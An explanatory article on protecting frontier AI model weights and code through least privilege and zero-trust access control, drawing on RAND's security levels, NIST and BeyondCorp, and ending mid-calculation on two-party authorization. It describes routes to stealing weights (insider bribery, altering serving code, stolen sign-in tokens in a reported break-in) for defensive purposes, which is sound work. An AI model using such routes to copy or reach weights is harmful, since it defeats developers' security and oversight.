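# Zero-trust and least-privilege access control for frontier AI model weights and code

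## What is protected, and from whom

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, use access control to decide who may read, run, change or copy their most valuable files. These files are the models, the code that trains and serves them, and the written research behind both. Access control for these files follows two principles from general computer security. Least privilege means that each person and program has only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Zero trust means that the system grants or denies each request based on current evidence about the requester, the device and the resource, rather than trusting requests because of the network they come from.

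Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. It sets out what it would take to protect a model from thieves ranging from hobbyists to the best intelligence agencies.

### Weights, code and insights

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND puts frontier models in that range and expects them to grow. During training, the software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase all progress. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways to bypass a security system entirely.

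Weights attract thieves because having them avoids the cost of training a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

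A developer can't revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The copy runs on the thief's own machines, needs no connection to the developer, and keeps working whatever the developer does to the original. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) added that whoever holds the copy can remove its safety training. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

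Training code turns data into weights. Serving code loads the finished weights onto chips and answers requests. A rival could learn a good deal from either. The code also matters for the security of the weights, because both programs have to handle them, and someone who can alter either one may be able to make it send the weights elsewhere.

The code implements algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, defines as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others concern what happens after the main training run, or how to serve a model cheaply. A stolen insight doesn't give a thief a working model at once, as stolen weights do, but it can improve every model the thief builds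 afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A rival who had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, if it had the chips, data and engineers to use the method. A thief without those resources could still sell it. Insights are also harder to protect than weights, since a short conversation can be enough to pass one on.

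### One set of weights in five environments

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The same two-terabyte file may pass through all five, and in each one people and programs need to do different things with it. Running a model means sending it an input and receiving the output, while reading the weights means seeing the numbers themselves. Anyone who can freely read all the weights can also copy them.

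The file begins in *training*, spread across many chips in a data centre. The training program reads and changes the weights at every step and saves copies to storage as checkpoints. The engineers in charge need to start and stop the run, correct its code and watch its error rate, but they rarely have reason to look at the weights themselves.

The *research environment* needs the widest range of access. RAND uses the term mainly for work on large models that have already been trained, and excludes experiments on small ones. A researcher who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) has to run and change it, and each experiment may produce another full copy. An interpretability researcher, who studies how a model arrives at its answers, has to inspect its inner workings while it runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft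 standard for very high security, lists interpretability research among the work that needs direct access to the weights, alongside training, fine-tuning and inference (running the model).

*Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of the model. Most employees only need to run it. The same is true of the AI agents that developers now use to work on their code, though these agents may have permissions of their own. The serving program reads the weights, and a small operations team copies them to new servers or swaps in a newer version.

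Customers send requests to the model through a *public API*, a software interface that gives them no access to the weights file. Some customers also fine-tune the model, but the developer's system makes the change and keeps the result. A customer can still collect enough answers to train an imitation, and RAND treats this copying as a form of theft. An API that also returns the probabilities behind each answer gives the imitator more data to train on.

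In *on-premises deployment*, another organisation runs the model independently of the developer. It needs a full copy of the model at its site, where its administrators control the machines and the developer's permission lists do not apply.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The disagreement is partly about what "access" means. RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require freely reading the whole file, so a developer can let many people run or fine-tune a model while letting very few copy it. According to Thiergart, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops as of May 2025.

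### How a system decides who gets in

Suppose an engineer wants to load a checkpoint for a fine-tuning experiment. Her computer sends a request to the server that holds the file. The server has to verify her identity, a step called authentication. She might use a password and a hardware key plugged into her computer, so that a stolen password alone would not be enough to gain access.

Next the server decides what she may do, a step called authorization. In the simplest arrangement, each file has a permission list. The list for this checkpoint might let her team read it, let the training program read and overwrite it, and give everyone else no access. If an entry covers her request, the server sends the file; otherwise it refuses. Either way, it logs the account, file, time and outcome.

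Programs go through the same access checks as people. A training job has its own account and secret key, and it may have wider permissions than any engineer on the team, so attackers have reason to steal the key.

Someone using another person's valid credentials can pass authentication. Authorization fails when the access list is too broad, and it does not protect against someone who belongs on the list and intends harm. A log does not prevent anything by itself, but it is useful if somebody reads it in time and the intruder cannot edit it.

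### Insiders, and outsiders who look like them

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* says an insider threat can come from anyone who "has or had" authorized access to an organisation's assets or knowledge of them, and who uses that access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. This group includes people with very little in common, and a measure that stops one of them may not stop another.

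Malicious employees may have a grievance, a buyer or a new job waiting. They log in with their own accounts and open files that their work entitles them to open. Permissions cannot stop them from doing this but do limit what they can take.

A server cannot distinguish a coerced or planted employee from one acting alone. But the organisation behind him can supply skills he lacks, and it can wait. RAND lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets its own person hired. Background checks at hiring may catch a plant, but they cannot catch blackmail that starts three years later.

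Careless employees mean no harm, but they leave a password in a shared document, or copy a checkpoint to a convenient disk and forget about it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could use exposed credentials and faulty settings, because the defender's mistake has already removed the hard part of the attack.

An outsider with an employee's credentials can log in as that employee. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software for which a fix had existed for more than two years. RAND remarks that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. This affects how much a developer should spend on such measures, because even one that trusts its staff completely has a reason to limit what each account can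 do.

A contractor or data-centre worker may have physical access to the machines without having an account on the system. Permission lists do not apply to someone who carries a drive out of the building, so protecting against this requires encryption, locks and escorts. RAND includes direct physical access and vendors with access to information among its routes to the weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

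RAND built its framework from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including national security staff and people from frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand.

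| Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most of their efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely thwarts them |
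| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

For every vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed. For example, RAND (2024) reported in its press release that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, compared with more than 80 percent for the most capable states. RAND describes the estimates as a rough centre of expert opinion, and they assume a target with only the ordinary defences of SL1.

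The access control requirements build from one level to the next. SL1 requires access control on sensitive assets and a log. SL2 adds hardware keys for sensitive actions, all of which must be logged. SL3 adds tighter control over every interface to the weights, approval by more than one person, and continuous monitoring. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs, and SL5 requires the stored weights to be kept on a completely isolated network.

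RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because it judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that covers them, but an engineer who takes bribes from a foreign intelligence service is probably a harder case than SL3 is meant to handle, because RAND's description of OC4 and OC5 includes skill in recruiting people.

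The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND called SL5 unachievable in 2024. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. None of the developers had published a security level that would confirm or refute the estimate.

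In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the 2024 scale for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added a second scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, with 44 attack vectors. A developer may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales. Here, "SL" alone means the 2024 scale.

The *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI developers, data-centre operators and government. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it sets out what SL5 adds to the catalogue or changes in it, starting with measures that take years to prepare. A web copy from the Task Force, marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still labelled version 0.1.

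## Least privilege and zero trust: two different demands

All of RAND's security levels include access control. A developer can make it stricter in two ways, and can do well on one and badly on the other. Least privilege means giving fewer people permission to touch the weights, and zero trust means demanding better proof from whoever tries to use a permission.

### Permissions no wider than the job

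In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Four of the principles directly concern who can access a file.

Saltzer and Schroeder define *least privilege* as giving every program and every user only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program that scores a checkpoint on a test has to read that checkpoint, but it doesn't have to read the others or overwrite any of them. If its account allows these things anyway, a bug could cause the program to do them by mistake, and a thief who steals its key could do them deliberately. Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves investigators fewer programs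 to examine when a permission is misused.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, adds an explicit time limit, which the 1975 wording lacks. It treats least privilege as the first line of defence for weights, because building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access. It also describes a dedicated team that tracks who has access to what and looks for permissions to remove. Without such a team, permissions tend to accumulate, since people change projects and don't complain about having too much access.

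*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. Suppose a developer creates a new folder for checkpoints and forgets to write a rule for it. If the default is refusal, the first researcher who needs the folder will be refused and will report the problem. If the default is to admit everyone who isn't on a blocklist, the whole company can read the folder and nobody has a reason to report it.

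*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If a tool that restores checkpoints after a crash skips this check, anyone who runs it can bypass the permission list. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the person may have lost permission since then.

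*Separation of privilege* requires two keys to open a lock, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes. For model weights, it usually means two-party authorization, in which a second authorized person must approve a sensitive action.

### How the office network lost its special status

Complete mediation depends on knowing the true source of each request. For a long time, many companies assumed that a request from inside the office network came from an employee. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an account of Google's internal security, compares this arrangement to a medieval castle with thick walls and one guarded gate, where anyone who got past the drawbridge had ready access to what was inside. The arrangement worked well enough while all employees were in company buildings.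 Laptops, phones and cloud services then moved much of the staff and data outside the network, and an intruder who got inside could still move around easily.

Google decided to treat its own office network as no safer than the public internet. Under this system, called BeyondCorp, access depends on the user and the device, wherever they are. An employee's laptop in a Google building connects to an "unprivileged" network with access to the internet and a few basic services. Employees reach the company's applications through a proxy, a server that receives every request first, whether they are at their desks or in a coffee shop. A website about the project, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, traces its start to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer don't name an attack and write only that Google's experience had shown that faith in internal networks was misplaced.

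The move took years, because Google first had to find out what its employees' computers were connecting to. It installed software on their devices that logged any traffic the new rules would have blocked, and it began blocking only where more than 99.99 percent of the traffic had complied over 30 days. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up on the deployment, reports some surprises, including services that Google had supposedly shut down but were still running with no clear purpose. Google also had to look for working practices that gave people more access than desirable or let them get around existing restrictions. An AI developer that has grown quickly should probably expect to find some of the same problems.

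### NIST's definition, tenets and components

The usual reference for zero trust is a publication from NIST, the US standards agency. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network "viewed as compromised". The paper traces the thinking to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of trusting a request because of its network location. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name.

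Their illustration is an airport. Passengers go through security once and then mill about near the gates, where everyone counts as trusted. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone, and the aim is to make it as small as possible by moving the check closer to whatever needs protecting. They list seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
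3. Each grant of access covers one resource for one session, with the least privileges the task needs.
4. Access depends on a policy that takes in current facts about the requester, the application and the device, and sometimes about behaviour and surroundings.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. The system authenticates and authorizes before it allows access, and does so again as circumstances change.
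7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues present these as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach.

Three components control access. The *policy engine* evaluates each request against the organisation's rules and logs the result. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The *policy enforcement point* sits between the requester and the resource and passes only the traffic that the administrator has allowed. It may guard a single server or a whole data centre, but it can't check what happens behind it. Placing an enforcement point at the entrance to a large data centre therefore recreates perimeter security on a smaller scale.

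The engine can either require every condition to hold or add up a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a developer gives 50 points for a hardware key, 30 for a company laptop and 20 for a familiar location, and grants access above 65. A thief who uses a researcher's stolen key on his own computer in her neighbourhood scores 70 and gets in. Requiring all three conditions would keep him out, but it would also keep the researcher out when she travels. That restriction seems reasonable for full copies of the weights.

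### Meeting one demand and failing the other

Least privilege limits how much authority exists, while zero trust sets the evidence required each time that authority is used. A developer can meet one demand without meeting the other, as two hypothetical examples show.

At the first company, only three people may read the finished weights, and each permission expires after a day. But the storage server accepts any request from the office network that carries one of their usernames. Despite the narrow permissions, an intruder who gets onto the network and enters one of those usernames can download the model.

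The other company checks that every request comes from someone using a hardware key and a company laptop with up-to-date software, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. But its access rule lets all 2,000 employees read every checkpoint, so any of them could sell one.

This company hasn't achieved zero trust by NIST's definition, which includes least privilege, even though it has installed everything people usually associate with the term. A real company could easily end up in the same position. In the system Ward and Beyer describe, the default rule admits any full-time employee on a company-managed device unless the application's owner writes a narrower one. The default would be adequate for a staff directory, but if the owner of a checkpoint store never replaced it, the store would be open to most of the company.

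This is also why a developer's statement that it uses zero trust doesn't show how narrowly it limits access. OpenAI, in an undated description of its security, lists "zero-trust architecture" among its protections and promises that nobody gains access to its models without its direct approval. An outsider can't tell from either claim how many people OpenAI has approved.

### Effective access: counting everyone who could reach the weights

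Even the number of approved people can understate how many people have access. Saltzer and Schroeder asked, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's permission list, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. His effective access is everything he could reach by using or changing the systems he controls.

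Suppose a developer stores its best model on a cluster of servers, and three groups of staff work with it.

| Group | People | How one of them could take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readers named on the permission list | 40 | Open the file and copy it |
| Administrators of the cluster | 15 | Take control of a machine that holds the weights, or add their own names to the list |
| Engineers who can deploy code to the server that loads the weights | 200 | Change the code so that it sends a copy elsewhere |

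If nobody belongs to two groups, 255 people could each reach the weights alone. If every reader and administrator can also deploy code, the total is 200. An auditor who counted names on the list would report 40, which is too low by a factor of at least five.

The 200 engineers account for most of the gap. None of them has permission to read the file, but the server has it, and they control what the server does. RAND's experts disagree about whether to cut authorized access to the low tens, but even if this developer cut its list from 40 readers to 12, up to 227 people could still reach the weights.

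It would gain far more by securing the code. Under mandatory review, a change goes live only after another engineer has approved it. Ward and Beyer's example application is a tool for such reviews, where engineers comment on each other's code and submit a change once the reviewers approve it. But review does little if an engineer can skip it by copying a program straight onto the server. Code signing prevents this. The build system, which turns source code into a running program, adds a cryptographic signature to each program it produces, and the server runs only programs with a valid signature. Signing depends just as much on review, because a build system that accepts unreviewed code will also sign malicious changes.

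With both measures in place, none of the 200 engineers can reach the weights alone by deploying code. That leaves the 40 readers and 15 administrators, plus anyone who can alter the build system or use its signing key. If five people can do that, the total is 60.

The administrators are harder to deal with because someone who controls the server may be able to switch off the signature check. If the developer also required a second person to approve the administrators' changes, with no way to bypass the approval, the total would fall to 45. Extending the rule to the five people who run the build system would reduce the total to the 40 on the list, making the list accurate.

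These totals include only people who could act alone. Two engineers who conspire can still write and approve a malicious change, and 200 engineers make 19,900 possible pairs. If a reviewer approves changes without reading them, one engineer can still make a malicious change alone. RAND includes signatures on the weights in a table of controls as a way to detect unauthorised changes, but they don't detect theft, because copying the file leaves the original and its signature intact.

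### One researcher's request, from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at home wants to fine-tune last month's checkpoint. Her project has permission to load it onto a particular cluster until Friday. Her company's system follows NIST's model and borrows some checks from BeyondCorp.

She starts the job from her company laptop. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. She has no connection to the storage server yet. The gateway in front of the server is the enforcement point, and it accepts only connections that the policy administrator has set up.

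The system next identifies the device and the person. The laptop presents a certificate, a digital ID that points to the laptop's record in the company's inventory. The researcher signs in with her password and hardware key and receives a token that soon expires. A thief who used the stolen token on his own computer would fail, because that computer has no certificate.

Now the engine applies the rules for this checkpoint. It confirms that she belongs to the project and that her permission hasn't expired. It looks up the laptop's record to see whether the disk is encrypted, the software is current and the antivirus program has reported an infection. It also checks the action she requested. Her permission covers loading the checkpoint onto the cluster but not downloading it to her laptop, so a download request would fail even with the same credentials.

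The device check is useful only if the device's record is current. Osborn and colleagues write that Google's inventory drew on more than 15 data sources, and that a change in a device's condition usually took effect at the gateways in under a second. A laptop that lacked a critical security update might be able to reach only the services that could repair it.

Her laptop passes. The engine logs its approval, and the administrator issues a credential for this session and signals the gateway to open a path from the storage server to the cluster. The fine-tuning job runs under its own account, so the system checks the job as well as the researcher, and the job's credential gives access only to this checkpoint. If she later wants to compare the result with an older model, she has to go through the process again, because approval for one resource doesn't carry over to another.

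The path closes when the job ends, when time runs out, or when a security alert leads the administrator to cut it off. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed a problem with revoking access while a file is in use. Letting the user finish may expose the data, but cutting them off immediately may wreck legitimate work. A dishonest user may also copy the file before access is cut off. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

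### Does zero trust really mean "never trust"?

Zero trust still requires trusting whatever does the verifying, so vendors' usual summary of it, "never trust, always verify", cannot be followed literally. In the simplest protected computer that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a supervisor program keeps users apart, and the protection fails if that program works incorrectly.

In a zero-trust system, the policy engine and the policy administrator take the supervisor's place. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that staff who can configure the engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that would otherwise be denied. They recommend monitoring both components, and logging and auditing every change to their settings. In the example of the 255, the people who run the policy engine would be an additional group, so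 a developer that lets six engineers edit the rules without anyone else's approval gives six more people a way to reach the weights.

The engine's decisions also depend on the accuracy of its records. Osborn and colleagues found typing errors and swapped identifiers in Google's inventory, and sometimes a record that combined data from two machines after a repair. They complained that such errors locked employees out. An error that attached a healthy record to an infected laptop would be worse, because the laptop could gain access and its user would have no reason to report a problem.

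Someone who takes over a server can bypass the ordinary checks, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes confidential computing as a defence against outside attackers and insiders. The processor keeps the model encrypted everywhere outside a protected area of the chip. A remote user can confirm through attestation that the chip is genuine and runs the expected code. The secret keys for this are built into the chip, so the developer can trust its server administrators less but has to trust the chip's manufacturer more.

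Zero trust removes the trust that comes with being on the right network and concentrates much of the remaining trust in a few components. This is consistent with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles if those components are small and simple enough to inspect line by line. But a single failure can then open every resource the policy engine controls.

An authorised person with a bad purpose gets past all these checks, just as she would get past a simple permission list. If someone had bribed the researcher in the walk-through, she would have used the same key, laptop and permission. Rose and colleagues accept that a malicious insider may still reach whatever the account is entitled to. Continuous monitoring may detect unusual behaviour, but she may not need to behave unusually to misuse her access.

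Proponents of zero trust reply that its purpose is to limit and record the damage. The bribed researcher can reach one checkpoint until Friday rather than every model the company has. A thief who takes over her account can't use it to move on to other systems. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on the accounts that can open what they want, so defenders at least know which accounts to guard most closely. This reply is plausible, but it is based on how the systems should work rather than on measured results. Rose and colleagues list attackers' response to zero trust as a gap in current knowledge.

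A later article in the *BeyondCorp* series reports that sending all requests through a shared decision system gave Google a common place to log them, which made incidents easier to investigate. But logs are less useful for weights than for many other secrets. Saltzer and Schroeder considered when it might be enough to know that information has leaked, and gave the example of a military plan, which a commander can replace after learning that the enemy has it. A developer has no such remedy for stolen weights. A good log can identify the thief, show which checkpoints were taken and perhaps prevent a second theft. But the first theft may be enough to cause the harm, so a developer has more to gain from reducing the number of people who could steal the weights alone.

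## Access that depends on who is asking

The most familiar way to protect weights from theft is to decide in advance who may access them. Because a server cannot measure intent, this approach relies on identity instead. It assumes that people the developer has identified and approved will use their access for its intended purpose.

The assumption is usually right, since most employees don't want to steal from their employer and would lose their careers if they tried. It fails when someone else uses an employee's identity, or when an employee uses their own access for another purpose. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for employees to look up internal documents about executives'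 visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven. If they are true, an identity check on that tool would not have stopped him, because he was an employee.

### One researcher, one checkpoint, two weeks

Suppose a developer keeps 40 checkpoints, and a researcher on its interpretability team needs to inspect one of them for two weeks.

Under *role-based access control*, permissions belong to a job role, and a person gets them by holding the role. Suppose an interpretability researcher needs one checkpoint for 14 days. If her role covers all 40 checkpoints, she can open all of them for as long as she stays on the team. Over a year, that gives her 14,600 checkpoint-days of access (one checkpoint-day is the ability to open one checkpoint for one day), when she needs only 14. An administrator could create a special role for that one checkpoint, but a team of 30 people with changing experiments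 would soon need dozens of special roles, and someone would have to remember to close each one. Roles are easy to audit, though, because an auditor can find out who can open a checkpoint by listing the roles that cover it and the people who hold them.

*Attribute-based access control* decides whether to allow a request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might allow the request if she belongs to the project studying this checkpoint, the date falls within the project's two weeks, she is using a company laptop, and she is loading the checkpoint onto the research cluster rather than downloading it. This gives her exactly 14 checkpoint-days, and her access ends automatically. But a manager who can add people to the project or move its end date can now grant access to the weights, even if nobody realizes he has that power. Auditing is also harder, because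 who can open the checkpoint depends on the date, the device and the project list.

*Just-in-time access* replaces standing permission with temporary access. When a researcher is ready to run an experiment, she states her purpose and receives access to the model checkpoint for, say, four hours. If she does this on all ten working days in a two-week period, she has access for 40 of the 336 hours. An intruder who takes over her account at a random moment could therefore reach the checkpoint immediately about 12 percent of the time. He could also request access himself, so this works much better if approval requires something he doesn't have, or if requests go to a person who might question them.

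Developers can combine all three. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists role-based and "context-aware" access controls. It also describes a just-in-time system for the weights. To get access, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

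### What keys, devices and short sessions prove

A hardware security key holds a secret number that never leaves the device. When an employee signs in, the server sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the secret, and the server checks the signature against the public counterpart recorded when she registered the key. The signature also covers the website's address, so an attacker can't collect a signature through a fake sign-in page and use it on the real one.

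A valid signature proves only that someone had the registered key at that moment, so the company has to establish the person's identity separately. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes both steps in a programme for outside security researchers. A government ID check connects a real person to an account, and from September 2026 a hardware-backed credential protects that account at each sign-in. The company needs both steps for employees too, since a security key works just as well for someone hired under a false identity. The procedure for replacing a lost key also matters, because an impostor who persuades the help desk to register a new one doesn't need the original.

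*Device binding* ties an account or a session to one machine. The machine holds a secret, ideally in a chip that won't release it, and uses it to sign its requests, so a copied session won't work elsewhere. But the binding doesn't show who is at the keyboard, and malicious software on the machine can send requests that carry its signature. Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea to the AI chips that handle the weights. These chips would have to authenticate each other before exchanging data.

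*Short sessions* limit how long a thief can use a stolen session. At ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model 18 times in an eight-hour session, but only a little over half of it in a 15-minute one. With 15-minute sessions, though, a researcher would have to sign in 32 times in an eight-hour working day, which is probably more than most people would tolerate. If the system renews sessions silently, it renews the thief's session too, so renewal should require a fresh touch of the key, at least for access to weights.

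### The Hacktron break-in

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron obtained valid sign-in tokens belonging to OpenAI employees. A sign-in token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that someone has already signed in. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, traces the break-in to a flaw in the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum. The flaw let the researchers reach users' tokens, which also worked on ChatGPT, and from there they could read files in an internal code repository. NDTV reports that they got into several employees' accounts.

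The researchers say they stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data, and people familiar with the repository told the Journal that it isn't thought to contain model weights. Identity-based access still performed poorly, because the tokens were genuine and anyone who presented them could act as the employee.

A token records a sign-in that has already happened, so even a strong sign-in check gives no protection once someone else has the token. Device binding would probably have made the stolen copies useless, and shorter sessions would have left fewer live tokens to steal. OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and sessions and narrowed what a forum token allows its holder to do. The narrowing applies least privilege to a credential, since a forum token only needs to give access to the forum.

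The researchers also proposed a small change to a document in the repository, and by their account it wasn't accepted. So changing the document required someone's agreement, while reading it did not. That may be tolerable for a document, but reading a file of model weights is enough to steal them.

### Vetting and the five sensitivity tiers

Keys and device checks help confirm that the requester is the person on the access list, and vetting is meant to help confirm that this person should be on it. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and to security-critical systems.

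| Tier | Checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure form | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus verified interviews with the person and with references | Give notice of travel; acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | As for SenL-4 | Special protocols for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

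The form imitates the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but the company may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

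US federal agencies also grade jobs by the harm their holders could do. The federal regulation *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sorts national security positions into three such levels. But an agency can find out more about a person than a private employer can. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and leave open whether it can be enough for SL5, where the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare a candidate. A false employment history prepared by such a service could pass a reference check.

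A developer can't get government clearances for its staff on its own. According to a separate RAND publication on personnel vetting, an applicant needs sponsorship from a government agency and official duties that require classified information. Working with a company's own model weights doesn't ordinarily meet the second requirement. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority as possible ways around this.

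In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls for the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. This may require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for them. Government involvement seems well justified for the few people who could take a whole model. The case is weaker for other staff, who would face slower hiring and more intrusive questions when the developer could often narrow their access instead.

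### Nationality as an attribute

Some access rules use nationality as a proxy for the leverage a foreign government may have over someone. The government may have legal power over its citizens, have their relatives within reach, or be able to offer them an attractive job at home. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce official US guidance that lists citizenship and nationality among possible screening criteria for outside developers of critical systems. They don't settle how to screen non-US citizens, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

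US export rules can require a developer to consider nationality when granting access. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. If sending the material to that country would need a licence, so does releasing it to that person. The rule uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it exempts US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum. It applies only to items the government controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule.

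These categories may work for licensing, but they are poor predictors of theft. The deemed-export rule does not cover an engineer with a green card and close family in a hostile state, but it may cover a colleague who left the same state as a child and has no ties there.

Barring employees by citizenship would also exclude many innocent people and miss some thieves. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 200 of them citizens of countries it worries about. Suppose also, with rates invented for this example, that one in 200 of this group would steal weights, compared with one in 2,000 of the rest. The company should expect 1 thief among the 200 and 0.9 among the other 1,800. Barring the whole group would exclude 199 innocent people and leave almost half the risk in place. An attacker who knew the rule would also recruit from the 1,800, and RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery and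 extortion, which work on them too.

The engineer whom federal agents arrested in October is a Saudi national, and the court filing describes contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A nationality rule directed at China, the country that worried OpenAI staff in the warnings NDTV reports, would not have covered him, and a rule broad enough to include him would cover many other people. The alleged contact with a foreign recruiter is far more specific than his nationality. The obligations from SenL-3 upward are meant to reveal such facts by asking about foreign contacts, outside work and travel, though a dishonest employee can lie about them.

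A developer might still reasonably consider citizenship, among other factors, when choosing a handful of weight custodians, as far as employment law allows. A citizenship requirement for the whole research staff excludes too many people for too little protection.

### Two-party authorization in numbers

Suppose 50 people are each allowed to open the weights alone, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised over a year, whether by bribery, threats, malice or a stolen account. If these chances are independent, the probability that none is compromised is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 39 percent.

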